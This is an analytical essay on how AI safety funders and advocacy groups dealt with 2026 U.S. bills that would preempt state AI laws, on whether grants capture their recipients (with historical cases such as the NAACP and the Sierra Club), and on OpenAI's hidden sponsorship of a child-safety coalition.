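The timing gives Leicht some support. In a May 21 letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition that had spent a year fighting preemption urged Trahan, who had previously been on its side, to reject any deal that would override state AI laws. ARI's advertisements began on June 1, three days before Trahan and Obernolte released the text, so ARI was objecting to preemption in general, whatever safety rules came with it.

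ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that the draft would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a maximum, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. States had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and he called restricting them "a generational mistake". In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie also quotes him as saying that Congress had many ways to pass AI safeguards without giving up state protections for children, civil rights and privacy. In a newspaper article that Keller quotes, though, Carson accepted that the draft preserved many state rules that apply after a model's release, and that Trahan was right to want federal standards.

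Trahan replied that she had taken the toughest state laws and made them national. She told an interviewer that states would keep their power over how companies deploy AI and could help enforce the federal rules, because "everyone is a little fearful of under enforcement in a Trump administration". Her description of the bill was more accurate than the advertisements. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself is mostly a problem of deployment, which states could still have regulated. But a state might also want to require child-safety testing during development, and its power to do so would have depended on where development ends.

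Some AI safety specialists also opposed the draft on safety grounds. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but still rejected overriding state laws in return, according to a Roll Call article reprinted by ArcaMax. So an AI safety group with no allies to please could have reached the same position as ARI, though it might not have run the same advertisements.

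The allies firmly opposed the draft. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "a disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Demand Progress organised a letter against it, which more than 130 groups signed, including the service workers' union SEIU. ARI helped with another letter, from 203 state legislators, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Michael Moore's office. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the legislators included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, so ARI was recruiting opponents of preemption as well as following them.

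### The bills that followed

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, according to FAI, a policy think tank. But states would have kept authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

Several critics changed their minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. Encode, which had joined the petition against preemption in May, called the new version "meaningfully better", and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Leicht liked it too. All three comments appear in the office's *What They're Saying*, which leaves out people who still opposed the bill. That collection includes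 no unions and consists largely of AI policy groups, so Leicht could be right about unions even though he underestimated how far a consumer group would move.

The bill then stalled. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would force through a bill of their choice in the weeks after the November election, possibly the FRONTIER Act itself (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Democrats won control of Congress starting in January, and Trahan has since revised her bill again.

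| Proposal in 2026 | State laws | Main safety rules | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | No state rules on model development for three years | Published safety plans, a stronger federal testing centre | Obernolte, as co-author |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overrides new state rules on audits, incidents and risk disclosure | Safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger state laws stay | Outside evaluation, power to block dangerous models, no binding federal standards | 0 |
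| MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws stay | Government approval before release | 0 |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Stronger state laws stay | Binding standards, government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the pace of development | 1 |

None of these had become law by December 4. That day, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the last three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and called the disappearance of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

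ARI's decision to wait looks good so far. Within six months, the proposals became stronger on catastrophic risk and no longer required the states to give anything up. The alliance doesn't deserve all the credit, because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in April, and the election gave Democrats less reason to compromise. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own bill to Trahan's bipartisan deal.

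Leicht can point to the last column of the table. Obernolte and two other Republicans sponsored the July bill. None of them has formally joined the revision, though Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. A bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto it if it passes. A strong bill with no Republican support may do less for AI safety than a weaker one that becomes law.

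Whether rejecting the June draft was a mistake therefore depends on odds that nobody knows. If a later law would reduce the risk twice as much as the draft, waiting is better as long as that law is more than half as likely to pass as the draft was. The later law would need a better chance than that if dangerous systems arrive before it does, and a smaller chance would be enough if state laws reduce some of the risk in the meantime. Delay is a serious drawback because, even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of its rules until 18 months later, in July 2028.

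### Can a movement keep up with AI safety?

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a broader argument Leicht made in 2025, starts from the observation that most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about catastrophe. A popular movement, Leicht argues, would have to draw on their worries about jobs, inequality or technology companies. It would also need simple demands that stayed the same for years, because members commit to a demand and feel betrayed when leaders drop it.

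He argues that AI safety advocates can't easily supply such demands because the useful ones keep changing. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be unworkable now. A campaign to regulate every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations might be unworkable too, though that threshold looked sensible when only a few models came near it.

Members also can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could watch the number of deaths fall as they moved from seat belts to speed limits. Even an apparent victory may leave the public no safer, for example if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally.

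Leicht expects such a movement to get stuck on old demands or drift towards more popular causes. He calls this drift "capture" because the popular causes take over the movement, but the term "movement capture" refers to a takeover by a funder. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with any AI law that sounded tough. He also thinks sponsored movements cast doubt on genuine public support.

The preemption fight fits part of this account. Demanding that Congress not override state laws was clearly a good position for AI safety groups in 2025, when Congress was offering nothing in return. It was less clearly good a year later, when federal safety rules were on offer, but the coalition kept making the same demand. ARI's advertisements also suggest some drift, at least in what AI safety groups say to voters.

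The bills now deal more directly with the risks Leicht cares about, and the SAFE AI Act would even let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. Encode changed its position within weeks once the preemption was narrower. But a professional group with a few dozen staff can change position far more easily than a movement with a million members, so Encode's example doesn't refute Leicht's argument about mass movements.

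He proposed instead narrow groups that speak credibly for one constituency, such as workers or artists, which is close to the case for cross-movement grants. His model was Encode, which had combined youth advocacy with work against sexual images of children. In 2026, Encode helped campaign against the draft he liked. Narrow groups may be less likely to drift, but they can still refuse a deal.

### A second cause

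*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, recommends that AI safety groups take no institutional positions on other subjects and cultivate champions in both parties. It argues that advocates must take sides on licensing, export controls and treaties, but that every opinion they give on immigration or the Middle East alienates listeners who disagree. It also compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the earth and then spends her spare time tweeting about zoning. People would doubt that she took the asteroid seriously.

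The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode's founder had been an intern for a left-wing congresswoman and that the group had deleted a blog post criticising the immigration enforcement agency. Encode replied that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties, and it has promoted Blackburn as well as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg. The blog post can't have helped AI safety much, and it gave a hostile newspaper material for a story.

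The essay's main precedent is climate change, which it argues became partisan partly because activists took up so many other causes. The 2010 climate bill fits that explanation poorly, because its main backers focused on climate and worked closely with big companies, and Republicans still abandoned them. The essay accepts that opponents will try to make an issue partisan however disciplined its advocates are.

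Some readers objected that AI safety had lost more by avoiding the left. One thought that people who distrusted commercial motives more would have been less willing to join the AI companies and more likely to oppose them from outside. Another replied that the left is a poor partner for people who expect AI to transform the world, because much of the left considers AI a scam. Others pointed out that many people in AI safety trace both its problems and other political failures to poor coordination, so they don't regard the other subjects as hobbies.

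The advice applies to what AI safety groups say themselves but doesn't rule out allies. Bannon and O'Brien both have many other causes, which is partly why conservatives and union members listen to them. LawAI could analyse the moratorium without endorsing their other views. The advertisement with the civil rights marchers is harder to defend under this advice. AI discrimination is a real issue, but an AI safety group that campaigns in those terms may sound to Republicans like another progressive organisation.

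### How much did money matter?

The allies seem to have done nearly everything in these two fights without AI safety money. The governors, the Teamsters and the country music industry had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium, and SEIU had its own reasons to oppose the June draft. So although the evidence that alliances can stop a bad bill is quite good, it mostly supports cooperating with allies, which takes an AI safety group some staff time, rather than funding them. Money most clearly supported expert work, such as spotting a flaw in a compromise overnight. Funders can get more of that work by paying their own side's lawyers.

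The alleged harm doesn't come from grants either. If ARI's allies limited its choices, they did so because ARI wanted their help again, and it would have faced the same pressure if no funder had ever paid them. But a funder could make the problem worse by helping groups that would refuse a deal to grow. The Young People's Alliance, whose education fund had received one of FLI's 14 grants, signed the letter against the June draft. It might well have signed without the grant, but a donor who agreed with Leicht would have been supporting an organisation that helped defeat a bill the donor wanted.

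Before funding applicants, such a donor could ask whether they would accept any preemption in exchange for strong federal safety rules, and which state laws they would insist on keeping. Public Knowledge turned out to have terms that Trahan could meet. A group that would reject any such deal could still be a valuable ally against the next moratorium, but strengthening it before negotiations over a federal law would be risky.

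## Does a grant change what the recipient says and does?

A donor who asks applicants about preemption wants to avoid strengthening an opponent. Applicants may worry that the money will gradually move their own views toward the donor's. This could happen in several ways, some of which leave far less evidence than others.

Suppose a parents' group that wants age limits on chatbots gets a grant from an AI safety funder. The funder might set conditions, such as a report on testing models for dangerous abilities, or might pay a year at a time and judge progress, as the Future of Life Institute does. The group might also anticipate what the funder likes and, hoping for a renewal, decide not to criticise a bill the funder supports. The funder would not have asked for this, so there would be no written request to show its influence.

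The funder may instead *select* a group that already agrees with it. The grant doesn't change what that group says or does, but parents with other views have less money to spread them. Finally, the *funded part of the group may outgrow the rest*. If the grant pays for three AI analysts while small donations pay for two people who answer calls from families, the analysts may set the group's priorities.

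### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis developed the idea of movement capture in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), based on the case of the NAACP, the main American civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century.

In the early 1920s the NAACP worked mostly against lynching and mob violence. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though it died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. But in the 1930s the NAACP shifted its focus to fighting school segregation, in a campaign that led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Francis argues that a funder was a main cause of the shift.

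The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund. Charles Garland had refused a million-dollar inheritance because he objected to capitalism, but the civil liberties campaigner Roger Baldwin persuaded him to take it and give it to radical causes. Garland told the directors not to try "to control the policy of any group or individual" they funded. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, totalled $3,365.50 and paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill. Until then, no foundation had supported the organisation and no donor had given it $1,000 or more.

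In May 1929 the fund's directors stopped accepting applications and began designing projects themselves. Morris Ernst, the treasurer, had complained that the fund lacked a clear purpose. That autumn a committee proposed spending about $300,000 on a legal campaign for the rights of Black southerners. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. A reduced plan in 1930 offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits about schools, segregated railway carriages, juries and housing, and left out racial violence. The directors approved it by six votes to five. They also took three of the five seats on the committee that would oversee the money.

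Historians had treated a 1930 memorandum by the NAACP's Walter White as the organisation's own plan for this campaign. Francis found letters suggesting that White wrote it to Ernst's instructions. White asked Ernst to tell him "specifically what you want". When he sent a draft, he wrote that it followed Ernst's suggestions and that he had "no pride of authorship".

Francis also read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted references to labor, education, voting and racial violence. Violence had the most references every year until 1931, and then education got much more of the board's attention. A decline in lynchings doesn't explain the timing well, because lynchings had already fallen sharply during the 1920s, while the board was still giving violence priority.

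The fund seems to have set the list of subjects, but a shortage of money and the judgment of the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, then narrowed it to schools. The fund lost much of its wealth in the Depression and in 1933 approved only $10,000. Houston decided that this was too little to fight segregation in both schools and transport, so he concentrated on schools. The NAACP also continued to seek an anti-lynching law, though with fewer resources.

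### Witt's more favourable account

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, gives the fund more credit in his book *The Radical Fund* (2025). ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund* notes that the fund paid for the early campaign against lynching and the plan to defeat segregation in court. In Witt's account, its money "allowed its directors to put issues on the political agenda". Francis describes the same grants and would probably agree, but she sees the directors' power to do this as the problem.

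Witt and Francis also start from different questions. Witt follows the fund across many causes, including labor and free speech. His *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund, Part I* (2025) offers the fund's world as one answer to what became of the Progressive movement after the First World War. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, describes the fund as a bet that radical philanthropy could help transform society. By that standard, *Brown* is a triumph. Francis follows one recipient and asks what its leaders wanted before the money arrived, so she gives more weight to private letters than to the fund's own record of a partnership.

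A lot depends on how one interprets the position of James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP during the 1920s and was the fund's only Black director. Francis presents him as outnumbered. In 1924 Johnson advised the fund to put the campaign against lynching first and school funding last, but the other directors preferred their own priorities. In March 1930 Johnson warned White that Ernst might have something in mind that he had not yet explained.

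But Johnson also sat on the three-man committee that proposed the legal campaign. A June 1930 outline that Francis attributes to him recommended attacking unequal school funding first. This could mean that he had given in, or that, as an NAACP leader, he was using his place on the board to get the organisation the largest grant in its history. The letters show that Ernst had the stronger position, but not what Johnson would have chosen with $100,000 and no conditions.

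It is also unclear whether the change left the NAACP's members worse off. Congress didn't make lynching a federal crime until 2022, so more money for the original campaign might have achieved little. Francis herself counts a great victory among the results of capture, since she thinks *Brown* would not have happened without the fund. That claim seems too strong, because another donor could have appeared in the 24 years between the plan and the ruling.

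In *What Money Can Do*, Dudziak (2025) hopes that wealthy people today won't use the fund as a model. She prefers donors like Charles Feeney, who gave away his fortune without a master plan, and thinks the civil rights movement's broader lesson is the power of mass mobilisation. Garland had started with something like Feeney's approach, but his directors abandoned it after seven years, frustrated by how little their scattered grants had achieved. An AI safety funder giving general support to unions would also be tempted to abandon that approach.

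### Did money lead the civil rights movement or follow it?

The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied a later period in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). They combined newspaper reports of protests with records of outside funding for civil rights organisations. They wanted to know whether professional organisations and wealthy donors had started the movement, as some scholars believed, and whether the money had then made it more moderate.

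*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises Jenkins and Eckert's findings on outside funding for the Black movement. The money arrived after Black communities had mobilised, and it fell after 1973, when disruptive protest had declined. Most of it went to moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that it steered the movement's organisations in a more moderate direction. But some donors also funded groups they knew to be militant, apparently to support them rather than to make them more moderate, and the grants didn't seem to distract activists from the more radical Black Power agenda.

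Herbert Haines (1984) found that funding for moderate civil rights groups rose between 1950 and 1970 and argued that radical groups helped cause the increase. Donors alarmed by riots, for example, might have become more willing to give to the NAACP.

Funders' choice of which groups to support explains much of the change in a movement that follows grants, even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a moderate group and a militant group each have ten paid organisers, and donors then pay the moderates to hire ten more. The moderates' share of the organisers rises from half to two thirds, although neither group's views have changed. Similarly, an AI safety funder that supports a child-safety group might change which parents legislators hear from, even if the group stays entirely independent.

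### "Hall of Mirrors"

The best quantitative evidence is about corporate giving. Before an American federal agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments from the public. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by big companies' foundations. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received money from such a foundation and commented on at least one rule.

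The researchers checked whether a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company's foundation gave it a grant. Companies often support nonprofits in their own field, so both may comment on the same subjects even without a grant. They therefore compared each pair's years with a recent grant to its years without one.

In an average year, a given company and a given nonprofit had a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule. A grant in that year or the year before raised the chance by 76 percent, to about 0.31 percent. The increase was 46 percent in the strictest test, which also accounted for years when either organisation was unusually active. In that test, grants made the year after a comment had no such association, so the companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for comments they had already made.

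The comments also became slightly more alike. Using software that gives more weight to rare words, Bertrand and colleagues found that a recent grant brought the two texts closer by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, or 6.1 percent when they compared each pair with itself. If similarity follows a bell curve, either change would move a typical pair of comments from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The 6.1 percent result is also statistically weak. If grants had no effect, there would still be between a 5 and a 10 percent chance of finding a difference at least that large.

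Because two comments can share words and still disagree, the researchers scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that recent grantees' attitudes differed systematically from their donors'. But the grants didn't bring the two sides' attitudes measurably closer either, which counts against the idea that companies were simply buying grantees' opinions.

The agencies seem to have paid attention to the comments. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about a third more often in these cases. The estimates allow for ordinary lobbying, but they are based on the agencies' explanations rather than the wording of the rules.

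The two main explanations are that nonprofits sell their comments, or that companies find nonprofits that already agree and give them enough money to take part. The first seems plausible in some cases. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, supposedly with no strings attached, to an association of children's dentists, which went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". But overall, the large rise in shared commenting and the tiny change in wording fit the second explanation better.

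Even then, an agency might take the nonprofit's comment as independent evidence because it doesn't know that the company helped pay for it.

### Are foundations like companies?

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that only 6.3 percent of corporate giving may be politically motivated. By contrast, AI safety funders who pay for advocacy mean to influence policy and usually say so. If one of them pays a union to analyse AI rules and both then comment on the same proposal, the grant has worked as planned. It would be more worrying if the union started to copy the funder's arguments or stopped making its own.

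A company usually wants to protect its profits and can time a gift around a rule that affects them. A foundation has no product to protect and is more likely to care about a broad subject for years, which makes it easier for a recipient to disagree with it about details. But some future AI safety donors will have made their fortunes from Anthropic shares, and a grant from one of them to a group that comments on AI rules would look a lot like the corporate grants in *Hall of Mirrors*.

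A recipient's position can be just as weak with a foundation as with a company, because either can refuse to renew its funding. It may even be weaker with a foundation, since a large charity may get a small part of its income from each of many companies, while a small advocacy group may get half its income from one foundation. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Hall of Mirrors* analysis for foundations, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how much an AI safety grant would change a union's comments.

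### The Sierra Club's donors

The Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, shows how a donor can influence a recipient's position on a subject unrelated to the grant. David Gelbaum, who made his fortune in hedge funds, cared about wilderness and opposed hostility to immigrants. *The Man Behind the Land* (Weiss 2004, Los Angeles Times) reports that in 1994 or 1995 he told Carl Pope, the club's executive director, that if the club came out against immigration "they would never get a dollar from me".

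Some members wanted the club to call for lower immigration because they thought population growth harmed the environment. The board adopted a neutral position in 1996, and in 1998 members voted 60 to 40 percent to stay out of the debate. Gelbaum then gave the club's foundation $101.5 million in two anonymous gifts. The money helped its wilderness programmes for young people grow tenfold.

In 2004, three candidates for the Sierra Club's board campaigned for tighter immigration controls, and two of them asked whether the anonymous donors were "calling the shots". Pope denied that any of those donors were pressing the club to oppose the candidates, and told the Los Angeles Times that the donors had not said whether they were happy or unhappy about the immigration debate (*2 Candidates Fault Sierra Club Finances*, 2004). Seven months later, Gelbaum described his warning from the 1990s but insisted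 that he had played no part in the election, which the candidates had lost heavily.

Gelbaum may have had no effect on the Sierra Club's position, though the timing looks bad. Pope had his own reason to oppose the candidates, as he thought their position treated human beings as the problem (Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future*). Members had also voted for neutrality without knowing who Gelbaum was. Still, nobody reading the paperwork for a grant to take children camping would have guessed that the money depended on the club's immigration policy. An AI safety donor who casually told a union president that he would never support a group that accepted preemption could create the same kind of unwritten condition.

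The club next took secret donations from the gas industry, which it was supposed to be watching. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* reports that the club received more than $25 million from the industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the head of the gas company Chesapeake Energy. The money supported Beyond Coal, a campaign to close coal-fired power stations. Chesapeake stood to gain because gas could replace coal. In 2009, while the gifts were still secret, Pope joined McClendon on trips promoting gas.

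Pope's successor, Michael Brune, said that the money came without conditions. In the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, he writes that the board had concluded, based on the science at the time, that gas might be needed during the move to cleaner energy. Many other environmentalists agreed. But local chapters were becoming alarmed about fracking, which releases gas by pumping liquid into rock and can pollute water. The members who complained were objecting to the donor's main business, but they didn't know about the donor.

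In August 2010 the board accepted Brune's advice to stop taking the money. The club gave up another $30 million it had expected, a quarter of its annual budget, and had to cut staff. A month later its chair still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". By 2012 Brune wanted the country to skip gas wherever possible. The slow change after the payments ended suggests that Chesapeake hadn't simply been buying the club's position. It's more likely that the money helped a sympathetic leadership overlook the club's chapters for a year or two longer, though new evidence about fracking would have changed some minds anyway.

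### What would count as harm?

A union that starts talking about dangerous AI models after taking a grant has changed, but the grant may not have harmed it. Its staff may have learned something, or the grant may have paid for work the union already wanted to do but couldn't afford. One test is whether the members would still want the money if they knew all its terms and effects. The Sierra Club's members couldn't judge this about the Chesapeake money because they didn't know about it.

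By this test, a union would be harmed if it gave up a bargaining demand to please a funder, or kept quiet about an AI company in which the funder owned shares. A child-safety group would be harmed if its director spent so much time on tests for biological weapons that bereaved families could no longer get her help. Silence is the hardest kind of harm to detect, because the group may never have published the position it dropped.

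A grant that makes a group grow can harm it even if the funder never interferes. Suppose a child-safety group has five employees and an annual income of $600,000, and a funder gives it another $480,000 a year to hire four people to work on advanced AI. The original five keep their jobs, but the new work now takes 44 percent of the budget and competes for the director's time. If the grant ends, she must replace $480,000 a year or dismiss four people. Even a generous and undemanding donor can create this problem. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, Gelbaum later cut his support sharply for several charities at once, including the ACLU itself and the Sierra Club's foundation.

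Francis expects funders to have the most influence over organisations that are new or in financial trouble and have few other donors. This describes the NAACP in the 1920s and many small parents' groups. Capping any one funder's share of the budget would help, but might mean turning down most of the money on offer.

If a funder withdrew, a union with 200,000 members could keep a $150,000 AI analyst by charging each member another 75 cents a year. Unlike most of the small group's beneficiaries, union members also elect their organization's leaders, so a president who neglected members' jobs to please a foundation would risk losing the next election.

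Dues give less protection if the grant pays for the union's only AI specialist, whose job then depends on the funder. Leaders can also give up that protection. The founders of the California farmworkers' movement relied on monthly dues and at first refused outside money, yet Francis and a co-author count the movement among those that private philanthropy captured.

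## Does funding an ally make its support look bought?

A grant can make a group's support less valuable even if it doesn't change the group's views. A legislator who has no time to study a chatbot bill may rely on a parents' group to judge whether the bill would help families. She learns something from the group's endorsement only because the group might have withheld it. If the group would endorse whatever its funder liked, she would learn only what the funder wants.

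Suppose a legislator faces 200 bills, 100 of which would serve the members of an independent group. The group endorses 80 of those bills and 20 of the others. Since 80 of the 100 bills it endorses would serve its members, its endorsement raises the chance that a bill does so from 50 percent to 80 percent.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone is paying the group to endorse everything. If so, it endorses all 200 bills, and if not, it endorses the same 100 as before. On average, she expects it to endorse 90 good bills and 60 bad ones, so its endorsement raises the chance that a bill is good to only 60 percent. If she put the chance of payment at 10 percent, the figure would be about 75 percent, so a slight suspicion does little damage.

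If the group declines to endorse a bill, the legislator can rule out that someone is paying it to endorse everything. The chance that the bill is good then falls to 20 percent, just as it would if she had never been suspicious. After that, the group's next endorsement again makes the chance that a bill is good 80 percent. A grantee that publicly opposes one of its funder's bills may therefore be more useful to the funder afterwards. Real legislators would be less trusting, since a funder could arrange an occasional refusal.

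A funder can also weaken endorsements without buying any. Suppose five independent parents' groups each judge bills separately, and a funder publicises whichever of them likes its bill. At least one would almost certainly endorse a good bill, but there is also a 67 percent chance that at least one would endorse a bad bill. A legislator who knows how the funder found the group, but hasn't heard from the other four, should again put the chance that the bill is good at about 60 percent, even though the group's support is sincere.

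These calculations treat an endorsement only as information. A union's support also brings votes and volunteers, which a legislator may want whatever the union's reasons for giving it. Suspicion that support was bought should therefore harm a small advocacy group more than a big union.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

The clearest recent case of hidden sponsorship in AI policy involves OpenAI. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, and the governor vetoed the bill that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with its rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival measure.

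On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would have made companies check users' ages, stopped chatbots from simulating romance with children and banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media's original measure would have let families sue. The joint version left enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the joint measure.

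Other child-safety advocates objected that the measure's narrow definition of "severe harms" would shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health. They also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone, and that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure if voters approved it (LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). The sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely.

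Three OpenAI lawyers had meanwhile set up a political committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. On April 1 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was paying for all of it and that groups supporting the coalition hadn't known. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) summarizes the Standard's findings most fully. In February the coalition's emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March the consultants asked groups to endorse some "core policy principles for AI child safety", without even the small-print disclosure. OpenAI's name was also not on the coalition's homepage or its list of members.

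The coalition launched on March 17 with 14 listed organisations. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third learned of it only when the Standard called. The head of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out beforehand and declined to join, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, said the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

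OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the measure in January, and the committee's official name included the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The name appears in a California filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company signed on January 22, more than two months before the Standard's report. But a busy charity director is unlikely to look up a committee's registered name before answering an email. A local television station also reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, which suggested that somebody else had started it (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*).

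The principles were vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that resigned may well have agreed with them. They left because of who had asked them to join, and how. Even an AI safety funder that lists its grants in a public database could make the same mistake if a coalition it funds doesn't name it when asking others to join.

OpenAI also had more to gain than most AI safety funders do, and a foundation with no AI shares has no comparable stake. The rules would have applied to OpenAI's own products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a company that sells age verification.

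OpenAI made a later gift in its own name. In November 2026, its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for a research network on AI and children. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). People can still question OpenAI's motives, but recipients will know where the money came from.

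### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

AI safety funders already face accusations of buying public support. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Weiss-Blatt put their total spending at more than $1 billion, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

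Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors supply much of the money, and her total may now be too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about that much in 2026. But a lot of the money pays for technical research, which is probably not meant to frighten voters.

The claim that the money created the distrust has much less support. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to be evidence of what donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than extinction. The Seismic Foundation poll, in which existential risk ranked last among people's worries, fits his account. If the donors' money had created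 those worries, extinction would probably rank higher.

The charges intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials attacked effective altruism by name, and a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

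In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) set out to document a planned campaign. Much of the article concerns an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July, asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter. Wang links them to effective altruism through their leaders' past jobs, political donations and funders. For example, one of Guidelight's leaders used to work at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. But Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022, and Guidelight's leader worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, so that payment is very weak evidence about a letter written in 2026.

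Wang establishes that the people involved know each other and share some donors, and that two advocacy groups openly helped employees publish a letter. None of this shows that a donor told the signatories what to think, and most signatories probably earn far more from AI companies than any nonprofit could offer.

Critics have a stronger case about secrecy in election spending. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to political committees, which would have had to name those donors if they had given directly. Transformer inferred this partly from the committees' disclosures (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*). The nonprofit's only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have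 come from others. Transformer pointed out that the main industry-backed committee, Leading the Future, named all its donors. Some of the safety side's money is public too, including $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given to one of the safety committees by July (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

This secrecy can hurt allies who had nothing to do with it. A teachers' union that takes a fully disclosed grant may still have to explain why other AI safety donors hide their names.

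### How funders and their defenders reply

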